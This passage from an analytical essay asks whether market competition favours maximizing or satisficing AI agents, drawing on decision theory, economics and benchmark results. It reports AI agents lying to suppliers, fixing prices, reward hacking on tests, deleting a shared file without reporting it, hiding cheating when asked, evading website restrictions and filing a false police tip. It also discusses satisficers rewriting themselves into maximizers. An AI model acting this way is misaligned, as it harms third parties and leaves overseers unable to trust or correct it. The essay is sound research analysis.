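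He also considered the worry that some competitor will always cut corners that careful ones won't. He suggested that if the gains from doing so are small, this matters only when competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. The contract contest shows how a small gain can matter, since ranking turned a 9% gain in quality into 81% of the business.

### Exploiting inconsistent choices

Trading partners can also take advantage of a badly designed AI agent. A *money pump* is a series of trades that a decision maker accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. Suppose a purchasing program prefers part A to part B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap a part for one it prefers. It starts with C and swaps it for B, then B for A, then A for C, paying a dealer $1 each time. The program has C again but is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat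 the series.

A maximizer that gives every part a single score can't be led to pay for a series of swaps that returns it to the part it started with. It pays only for swaps that raise the score, and returning to the original part would return the score to its original value. This suggests that competition will ruin decision makers with inconsistent preferences and leave the maximizers.

But satisficing need not be inconsistent. A satisficer that sorts parts into acceptable and unacceptable has no cyclic preferences for a dealer to exploit. It may pay once to exchange an unacceptable part for an acceptable one, but then it has no reason to pay again. If it treats all acceptable parts as equal, a dealer can still persuade it to swap an excellent part for a barely acceptable one. This loss is limited because the satisficer won't accept a part below its aspiration level, whereas a money pump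 can continue until the agent has no money left.

An aspiration level that changes with experience could make the program vulnerable to a money pump again. A dealer might show the program many good offers until its standard rises and it pays for a better part, then show it only bad offers until its standard falls and it accepts the old part in exchange for the better one. Programmers can prevent this by forbidding the program to accept any part that scores lower than the one it has. The program still doesn't have to look for the best part available.

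Predictability is probably a bigger problem for satisficers in practice. A seller who knows that a buyer accepts the first quote at or below 90 has no reason to quote 85. If every seller who could charge less learns this, the satisficer's average price rises from 85 to 90. A buyer known to compare 20 quotes gives sellers a reason to undercut one another. The satisficer's best defence is to keep its aspiration level secret, which is difficult if many customers use the same product with the same default setting.

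### Satisficers that become maximizers

Chance can make a satisficer inconsistent over time, which gives it a reason to change itself. A reader of Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) illustrated this with a game show. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns them down. Before the toss, her expected prize is nine only if she will refuse the offer. But once she has won, nine is enough to satisfy her, so she may accept it. She therefore has a reason to change herself before the toss so that she will hold out for ten.

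Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will take the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected prize is therefore 8.5, which is below her target. If she turned herself into a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten and her expected prize would be exactly nine, so the change is acceptable to her.

Armstrong's own argument is more general. If *U* is the quantity that the system wants enough of and E is its expected value, then

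E(*U*, if a maximizer of *U* exists) ≥ E(*U*, if a satisficer of *U* exists).

The inequality holds because the maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected *U* and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. It can fail if others punish a system specifically for being a maximizer. When it holds, a satisficer with a plan that meets its aspiration level could also meet that level by creating a maximizer and leaving the planning to it. For a system able to improve itself, this may be much easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers unless programmers ban every version of this trick.

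Competition affects how strong this reason is. Sally has to change only because her target equals the highest average the game allows. With a target of 8.5, she could take the nine paperclips and remain a satisficer. Similarly, an AI agent has many ordinary ways to reach a modest target, but few if the firm sets the target at its strongest rival's best result, and building a maximizer may be one of them.

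A satisficer that chooses a whole strategy in advance doesn't need to rewrite itself. Sally could decide before the toss to refuse the first offer, and then stick to that decision. In this game she would act just like a maximizer. In an easier game, where several strategies reach her target, she could still choose among them by her usual rule.

The strongest replies to Armstrong concern how programmers write the utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. A plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips produces ten on average, so a system that aims for an expected number of at least nine would accept it. If the formula ignores paperclips beyond the ninth, the plan is nearly worthless and making nine is far better. A paperclip maximizer would take the gamble, so a system with the capped formula has a good reason not to hand its job to one.

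Another reader went further and proposed a score of 1 for between eight and eleven expected paperclips and 0 for anything else. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot and score 0. Armstrong replied that such a system is already a maximizer, with a limit on its utility, and the two agreed that they were mostly arguing about words. Whatever it is called, the system can still keep trying to become more certain of its result, like the maximizer with the pink car.

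*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes agents that instead try to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. If Sally aimed for exactly 8.5, a maximizer she built would average nine and miss her target. This removes the appeal of building a maximizer of the same variable, though the system could still hit its target by extreme means. Armstrong's argument is therefore a serious warning about satisficers that only set a minimum and can rewrite themselves, but it is much weaker against other designs.

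### Scores without a ceiling

Developers put more direct pressure on models by keeping whichever version scores highest. Buyers encourage this if they choose products by their scores. Shahidi and colleagues expect benchmarks, or standard tests, to play an important part in these choices, alongside word of mouth and a justified worry that developers will game the tests. They don't expect customers to demand perfect AI agents, any more than customers demand perfect human ones.

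Tests of AI systems that run businesses usually score them on money. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews tests in which AI agents manage online shops, a supermarket or a vending machine, and finds that the tests mainly measure the accumulated economic outcome. More money always raises such a score, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings has to keep improving it, even if every customer would be happy with a lower-scoring agent.

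Satisficers can also score well, so evidence that better systems earn more is not enough to show that competition favors maximizers. To show that, an experiment has to distinguish the reward for improving a result that is already good enough from the reward for being more capable.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win sales, votes and attention on social media. For each task, the models wrote messages about 1,024 real products, election candidates or news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by another AI model, compared two drafts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models to produce more messages like the winners. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

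El and Zou compared the trained models with the original versions on 1,024 new cases per task. A separate model checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The results below are for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
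| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The gains also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales messages in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

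Training for success usually made the messages less honest, but success and dishonesty were only loosely related. Qwen's sales messages became more misleading but barely more successful, while Llama's social media posts won more often even though disinformation fell by more than a quarter. The increase in dishonesty also varied in size, and for Llama's sales messages it was only about three more misleading messages per thousand. Dishonesty carried little penalty in this set-up because the simulated customers saw the messages but not the facts behind them.

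The experiment is good evidence that developers who select for a commercial score can get unintended side effects. It is weaker evidence that competition rewards maximizers. Choosing the better of two drafts is weak selection, and the trained model doesn't compare many drafts before it answers. It has learned a style that sells. A satisficer could use the same style and stop at the first message it expected to do well enough.

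### A year with a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson built *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulated vending machine business, to test AI agents' ability to stay coherent over long periods as they make a series of business decisions. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Each agent runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored on how much money it has at the end.

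In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, each model started with $500. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, xAI's Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. GPT-6 Sol also won three of four games in the "arena", where the models compete at the same location. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of them all with $15,515.

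All the models are told to do whatever it takes to maximize the final balance, so the ranking can't show whether maximizers beat satisficers. A good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's result. With the models this far from the maximum, a satisficer with a target of $20,000 would never reach it, so it would keep going and behave much like an equally skilled maximizer. A useful test would run the same model under two instructions, one to maximize the balance and one to stop at a target low enough for it to reach.

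Ruthless behaviour can be a rough sign of how extreme an option an AI agent will take. Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and took part in price-fixing. Its successor, Opus 4.8, stopped the deception, fixed prices less often and earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) traces the lower earnings to poor business skills, so the comparison supports the case for maximizers less than it seems to. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty.

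Opus 4.8 also earned less at its highest reasoning setting than at the next one down, although it produced about five times as much text. Andon Labs suspects that the extra text filled the model's limited working memory, so it had to compress its notes more often and forgot things. The result shows that more effort per decision can lower the score, but it isn't a clean test of optimization strength, because a better-designed system might have used the extra thought well.

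Results from other models show more clearly that a more ruthless model does not always earn more. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who had a faulty item and still earned more in the arena than Opus 4.7, which refunded none. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, yet it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The September results fit this pattern, since all three models deceived suppliers but their earnings differed by thousands of dollars.

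The arena still resembles the contract contest, because customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Pressure to undercut can lead competitors to break even an agreement with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

Telling AI agents to maximize has so far achieved little with real money, and evidently doesn't make them maximizers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an order to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in fake invoices, and earned nothing. Most also chose to sleep for more than half the time, one for over 40 hours in a row.

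Andon Labs ran a larger trial in late 2026 that banned cold emails and required easy refunds. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. A funeral-programme business listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* made two sales but lost $503.

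The model that did the least won a contest judged on profit. This is only weak evidence in favor of restraint, because 77 hours is too short for most new businesses to recover their starting costs. A maximizer that correctly judged the odds would also have spent little.

### Bargaining on a person's behalf

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of an agent's capability from the effect of bargaining hard. In December 2025, 69 employees gave AI agents lists of belongings to sell and things they might buy, with a budget of $100 each. The agents then bargained among themselves without human help. In the run with binding deals, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

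Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every AI agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

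Some participants had also told their AI agents to bargain hard, while others had asked them to be friendly. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell. The items aggressive sellers did sell went for about $6 more, but almost all of this came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. After controlling for asking price, Anthropic found no significant effect of the aggressive instructions.

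This is better evidence for capability than for maximizing. An asking price works somewhat like an aspiration level, so the result also fits the idea that sellers with higher standards get more. But people ask more for better things, and the study randomly assigned models, not asking prices or bargaining styles. An aggressive manner is also different from strong optimization, since a polite negotiator can hold out for the last dollar. And the participants were trading with colleagues, whom some of them wanted to treat kindly.

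The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Customers who can't tell a better bargain from a worse one have little reason to pay for stronger bargaining, unless they see a published score and decide they need it.

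## Why buyers might prefer agents that hold back

Buyers of AI agents suffer some of the damage that strong optimization does, as well as enjoying the gains. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments in 2022, thinks this could keep maximizers from taking over the market. People who fear maximizers usually believe that one with a slightly wrong goal would do great harm. If they are right, buyers have a reason to prefer agents that optimize less strongly.

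Grace describes a rough spectrum that starts with a thermostat. Slightly more advanced thermostats adjust the heat better or also control the windows. Much further along, a system keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. A perfect utility maximizer is at the far end, but no physical system can get there because exact maximization takes too much computation. Grace uses *pseudo-agent* for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a perfect maximizer, including people.

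A *weak pseudo-agent* makes some result much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it or modifying itself to pursue it more consistently. Grace imagines a machine built from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules, it might reliably tidy a house or run someone's social media account. But it would not discover strange new ways to tidy a house, and it would have no tendency to become a maximizer unless one of its rules led it to change itself. A satisficer does search for new plans, and may come across extreme ones.

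Buyers want goal-directed systems because the owner only has to state a goal, and the system plans how to reach it and does the work. A maximizer does this better than a weak pseudo-agent if the stated goal is exactly right, but if the goal is slightly wrong, pursuing it harder produces more results that the owner didn't want. The same mechanism also causes small, annoying surprises, so Grace's argument doesn't depend on buyers worrying about the end of the world. The most profitable design probably achieves much of what its users want but stops before the side effects outweigh the gains.

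As minor evidence, Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace also doubts that pressure to be consistent, such as the threat of a money pump, must turn a system into a maximizer. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict in how it treats oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still form a cycle. Grace expects such failed corrections to be less common than real improvements, but they show that the pressure is limited and may act slowly.

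### How much strength to buy

A small model makes the argument about side effects more precise. Let *s* be optimization strength, and suppose it brings the buyer a benefit of 10*s* and causes harm of *s*². Each extra unit of strength adds the same benefit but more harm than the last. A buyer who bears all the harm gains

10*s* − *s*²,

which is highest at *s* = 5. The benefit there is 50, the harm is 25 and the buyer keeps 25. At *s* = 10 the harm would cancel the whole benefit, so this buyer would refuse the extra strength even as a free upgrade.

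Now suppose the buyer bears only a share *h* of the harm and other people bear the rest. The buyer's gain is then 10*s* − *hs*², which is largest at *s* = 5/*h*.

| Share of the harm the buyer bears | Strength chosen | Buyer's gain | Loss to others | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Three quarters | 6.7 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Half | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A quarter | 20 | 100 | 300 | −200 |

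In every row, the buyer wants a limited amount of strength, as Grace argues. But a buyer who bears half the harm chooses twice the strength that is best for everyone, and the buyer's gain of 50 comes entirely at other people's expense. Grace remarks in an aside that buyers will probably want more agency than is socially optimal because some of the side effects fall on others.

The model assumes that harm grows faster than benefit. If the two grew in proportion, the buyer would want either no strength or as much as possible. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect harm to grow faster, but nobody has measured the curve for a real product. Competition can also change the benefit. If each unit of strength is worth 20 because the better result wins the whole contract, even a buyer who bears all the harm chooses *s* = 10.

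Progress in alignment also weakens buyers' reason to prefer agents that hold back. Suppose better methods cut the harm at every level of strength to a quarter, so that it is *s*²/4. A buyer who bears all the harm now chooses *s* = 20. Total harm rises from 25 to 100, but the benefit rises from 50 to 200, so the buyer is much better off. A buyer who bears half the harm chooses *s* = 40, where the benefit and the harm are both 400. The improvement makes this buyer better off but produces no net gain for everyone combined.

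### Paying only for what can be counted

Economic theory also explains why an employer may prefer an employee who doesn't pursue a target too hard. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose a warehouse worker packs parcels and checks them for damage. The firm can count the parcels packed but can't measure the checking. The worker doesn't mind working eight hours a day for a fixed wage and has no preference between the tasks, so they will split the day as the firm asks. The firm needs both, and the value of a day's work is the hours of packing multiplied by the hours of checking. The firm asks for four hours of each and gets a value of 4 × 4 = 16.

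The firm then offers a bonus for each parcel. The worker stays for ten hours and only packs, because checking earns no bonus. With ten hours of packing and none of checking, the day's work is now worth 10 × 0 = 0. Any smaller bonus would have the same effect, since it would still make packing pay better than checking, so the firm's best bonus in this extreme case is zero. If the worker found it tiring to do only one task, they would still do some checking, and the best bonus could be positive but smaller than if packing were the only task.

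The parcel count in this example is perfectly accurate, so counting better wouldn't help. The loss occurs because the bonus draws effort away from checking. The result supports restraint more strongly than a complaint about bad measurements would, because even a principal who can measure one task well may not want an employee to maximize it.

Holmström and Milgrom also showed that an employer can use rules in place of incentives. If the firm has to keep bonuses weak because performance is hard to measure, it gains more from forbidding activities that compete with the job. The firm can also assign the tasks to different people, giving the packers a bonus and the checkers a fixed wage. A buyer of AI agents can similarly block certain commands or have a separate system review the work.

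The flat wage only works because the employee is willing to do the checking without extra pay. AI systems may be similarly willing if they learned from people who took care over their work. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue that language models don't behave like maximizers because they learned mainly by imitating human text. They find it hard to imagine such a model compulsively recounting paperclips. But they warn that newer reasoning models go through a second phase of training, which rewards correct answers in fields such as mathematics where a program can check them. This is like adding a bonus for parcels in the warehouse example, and it may improve the measured skill while weakening unscored human-like habits.

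An experiment with coding agents suggests what can happen when only measured work counts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of them cheated to pass, although they had no earlier submissions from teammates to copy. That is a high rate for agents that could have done the task. The figure comes from a single instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the cheating a different one would have prevented.

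### Appointing an aggressive manager

A firm facing a rival has another reason to choose its manager's goals carefully, because the rival will respond to them. John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) showed that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by appointing a manager who cares about something else. This is called *strategic delegation*.

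Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The demand intercept minus the unit cost is 1, so if they make *q*₁ and *q*₂, each earns

1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂

on every unit. If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 1/3 and earns 1/3 a unit, for a profit of 0.111.

Firm 1 now appoints a manager who gets a bonus of 0.25 for every unit sold. The owner can recover the cost by paying a lower fixed salary. The manager increases output to 1/2, and firm 2, which knows about the bonus, does best to cut its output to 1/4. The profit per unit falls to 1/4, but firm 1 sells so much more that its total profit rises to 0.125. However, firm 2's owner can offer a bonus too. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's choice, both offer 0.2 a unit, and both firms earn less than they did without bonuses.

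| Managers appointed | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aggressive | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Only firm 1's aggressive | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Both aggressive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Neither firm can raise its profit by changing its manager alone. If firm 1 returned to a profit-maximizing manager while firm 2 kept its bonus of 0.2, firm 1's profit would fall from 0.08 to about 0.071. Customers benefit from the bonuses, which raise total output from 0.667 to 0.8 and lower the price. The owners of AI agents could end up in the same position as the firms, each choosing a more aggressive system than they would if they could agree on a limit.

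But firm 1 gains from a visible commitment to produce a lot, and it can make that commitment without a maximizer. A simple program that always sets output at 0.5 units would earn the same profit of 0.125, as long as firm 2 believed the program wouldn't change. A satisficer with a fixed sales target could do this too. If firm 1 keeps its instructions secret, firm 2 can't respond to them, and firm 1 does best with a manager who maximizes profit. The theory therefore applies better to a widely known AI agent with fixed settings than to private instructions that a firm can change quickly.

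When firms compete on price, the result reverses, and owners do better with softer managers. If firm 1's manager is known to keep prices high, firm 2 can raise its price without losing many customers, and both earn more. For example, let each firm's sales be 1 minus its own price plus half of its rival's price, with no production costs. Managers who maximize profit charge 0.667, and each firm earns 0.444. If both owners appoint softer managers, who set prices as if each unit cost about 0.09 to make, the price rises to 0.727 and each firm's profit rises to 0.463.

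So firms that compete fiercely may still want to buy restrained AI agents, but this restraint makes their customers pay more. The restraint also depends on firms being able to trust what they see of each other's agents. In the vending-machine contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A rival that kept its price high would have lost sales.

### What customers notice and choose

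All these reasons for restraint depend on buyers recognising what they are getting. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that consumers' choices push AI models in a fairly harmless direction. In biology, a trait can spread even if it makes life worse for those who choose mates with it. For instance, some women may prefer unfaithful men and have sons who also father many children, so the preference spreads even though it hurts the women. An AI model can't spread this way, because it "reproduces" when satisfied customers pay for the next version.

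According to Marginal Revolution, this rewards usefulness and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Armies may also buy AI models, and they place extreme value on obedience. The blog concludes that the main danger comes from evil or badly mistaken people giving orders, and that a large consumer market could be a useful counterweight to the military one.

The argument is reasonable for behaviour that customers can judge, but sycophancy is an exception. A customer who enjoys flattery and buys more of it may be making worse decisions because of it, much like the women in the biological example. Obedience also differs from mild optimization, because an obedient AI agent told to win by any means may take extreme options while staying within its orders.

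Users complain when AI agents do more than they were asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports from public websites. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, with some reports in more than one category. It rated about 79% as causing no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, 17.1% as hard to fix and 3.4% as severe. Grace's argument would predict this pattern of many minor problems and a few severe ones.

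The collection can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many jobs went well, and the reports are unverified. It also includes only what users noticed and posted. Still, 1,566 complaints about overeagerness are decent evidence that some buyers consider it a defect.

Buyers can now compare products before something goes wrong. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

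*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an AI agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

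Differences this large should matter to a buyer. If each case of cheating costs $50 to find and repair, an agent that cheats on 0.8% of jobs adds an average of $0.40 to the cost of each job, and one that cheats on 50.9% adds about $25. Everyday work likely offers fewer temptations than scenarios written to reveal cheating, so the real difference is probably smaller. The estimates are imprecise, and the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

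AI agents that rarely cheat seem able to perform nearly as well as those that cheat often. Grok 4.7 earned about 14% more than Claude Opus 5.5 in the September vending-machine test, but cheated about twelve times as often in Gray Swan's scenarios. Two models are far too few to establish a relationship, but this comparison is little evidence that buyers must accept frequent cheating to get a profitable agent.

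Developers have evidently learned to reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The drop may have come from customer complaints or from the developers' own fears about safety. The tracker contains no sales figures, so it can't show that customers rewarded the more careful models.

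A low cheating rate also doesn't prove that an AI agent optimizes mildly. A maximizer with well-enforced limits might search much harder than a satisficer and never cheat. And the AI agent that deleted the shared file may have been a satisficer that took the first option that freed enough space. The buyers in these examples want an AI agent that stays within bounds, and a satisficer does this only if its rule for a good-enough result includes those bounds.

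### Harm that buyers do not see

The first serious objection to relying on buyers is that they may not notice all the harm they bear. In the same model, suppose a buyer bears all the harm but notices only half of it. The buyer chooses *s* = 10 and expects to gain 50, but the true harm is 100, so the real gain is zero. A buyer who notices only 40% chooses *s* = 12.5 and expects to gain 62.5, but loses about 31.

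Asking the AI agent what it did may not uncover the missing half. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and most didn't disclose it when asked. The institute counts any action outside the permitted scope or explicitly against the rules as cheating. It uses another AI model to search the full record of each run for such actions. This monitor can miss some, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds. A buyer who looks only at the finished work will probably catch less.

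*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation group METR, includes 25 incidents in which an AI agent both overstepped its bounds and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But none of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Buyers who monitor their agents could therefore detect much of the harm, and a monitoring service could restore some of the restraint that Grace expects.

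Tests of single AI agents may also underestimate the harm to buyers who use many together, so a firm that chose an agent for its low individual rate of cheating could be disappointed by a team of them. Vaid found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Having an AI reviewer reject the teammate's cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards.

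### Harm that falls on other people

Even a buyer who sees everything may not care about damage to strangers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude acting on real websites in ways Anthropic hadn't intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to avoid its browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local governments.

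Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. But avoiding a database fee saves the user money at the expense of the agency that runs it, so a customer who cared only about the result might welcome it. In the case of the sensitive form, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police had to deal with the false tip, and no user of the model gained anything from it.

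Anthropic found most of the cases only when it reviewed records of past runs from July 2026. One operator of a URL-shortening service contacted the company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of records it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so a customer can't use the report to estimate how often Claude does this or to compare it with a rival.

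Overreach did cause problems for the developer. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools were reliable, and it had to brief the White House and every agency involved. IANS links the disclosures to a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that, after earlier incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some training and releases, slowing others, and giving some models to selected partners first. Neither company stopped development. These problems encouraged restraint, but they came from the companies' own caution and from governments more than from customers leaving.

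Liability law could make buyers take other people's losses into account. In the model, making a buyer pay for three quarters of the harm instead of half reduces the strength the buyer chooses from 10 to 6.7 and raises the total for everyone from 0 to 22.2. According to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is still unclear whether the developer, the firm using the AI agent or nobody is liable for the harm the agent does. A firm that expects nobody to be liable has little financial reason to pay for restraint that protects strangers.

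Even full liability fails if the buyer can't pay for the harm. Suppose a small company can lose no more than its assets of 30. Up to about *s* = 5.5, its liability grows with the harm, and choosing 5 earns it 25 as before. Beyond that, its losses stay at 30 while the benefit keeps growing. At *s* = 20, the company gains 200 − 30 = 170, and the harm is 400. It would therefore prefer as much strength as it could get, unless someone else restrained it.

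Insurance could provide the missing money, but its effect depends on how insurers set prices. If the premium is the same for every customer, a buyer pays nothing extra for a stronger system and so has no reason to hold back. If the premium matches the expected harm at each level of strength, the buyer bears the full cost in advance and chooses *s* = 5. To price policies this way, insurers need reliable accident rates for individual AI agents. They might start with cheating rates such as Gray Swan's, but they would also have to know how much each kind of cheating costs.

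### Learning after the accident

Grace's argument works best when mistakes are small and frequent, because buyers can try a system, dislike the side effects and choose a milder one. Rare disasters don't give them that chance. Suppose an AI agent earns a firm $200 on each job and causes a $1 million accident once in 1,000 jobs on average. Accidents then cost the firm an average of $1,000 a job, for an average net loss of $800. Yet there is a 61% chance that the first 500 jobs pass without an accident. The firm would then have gained $100,000, and its managers may decide to use the agent more.

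Among 100 such firms, about 39 would have had an accident by then, and the others could learn from them. Public records of incidents and independent tests therefore matter more for rare disasters than for everyday annoyances. But firms may prefer to keep their accidents secret, and customers may not recognise a small incident as a warning of a larger one.

Developers may also remove the small annoyances without removing their cause. An AI agent that stops deleting colleagues' files will attract fewer complaints, even if it would still take an extreme option in a situation its testers never tried. Customers would then lose the warning signs that Grace expects to restrain them, and might choose a stronger system just because the current one was so pleasant to use. If the first serious accident is irreversible, they will come to prefer a milder system too late.

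## How firms and managers satisfice

Researchers who study how managers make decisions have often found that they set a target and stop looking for better options once they reach it. If competition removes satisficers, it should have removed most of these managers from business long before anyone built an AI agent.

Richard Cyert and James March built on Simon's work on satisficing in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Standard economics treated the firm as a single actor that picks the most profitable price and output. Cyert and March described the steps a firm takes to reach such decisions.

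A firm compares its latest result with its aspiration level, which may be a target for profit, sales or market share. If the result is high enough, the firm carries on as before. If it is too low, managers look for a remedy close to the problem. After a drop in sales, for instance, they might change discounts or advertising before they consider a new product. They examine remedies more or less one at a time and accept the first satisfactory one. If none of these remedies works, they search more widely, and if that fails too, they lower the aspiration level.

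In good years, results exceed the target and part of the surplus turns into slack. The firm may pay higher wages than it has to, allow generous budgets or keep staff it could do without. Managers who are meeting their targets have little reason to look for savings. When results fall, they can cut the slack, which gives the firm time to find a better remedy. A satisficing firm may therefore enter a bad year with reserves that a maximizer would lack, unless it had deliberately kept some as insurance.

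### A target that follows results

In this theory, the new aspiration level depends on the old one, on the firm's own recent result and on its rivals' results. A simple version of the rule is a weighted average,

new target = 0.6 × old target + 0.3 × own result + 0.1 × rivals' result.

Suppose a firm aimed for a return of 10% and earned 6%, while its rivals earned 8%. With illustrative weights of 0.6 on its old target, 0.3 on its own return and 0.1 on its rivals' return, its new target is 6 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 8.6%. The firm still falls short, so it keeps searching, but it would now accept a remedy that raised its return to 9%, which would have missed the old target.

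If no remedy works and the results stay the same, the target keeps falling. Where it stops depends on how much attention the firm gives its rivals.

| Weights on old target, own result and rivals' result | Target after one year | After two years | After three years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 8.4% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
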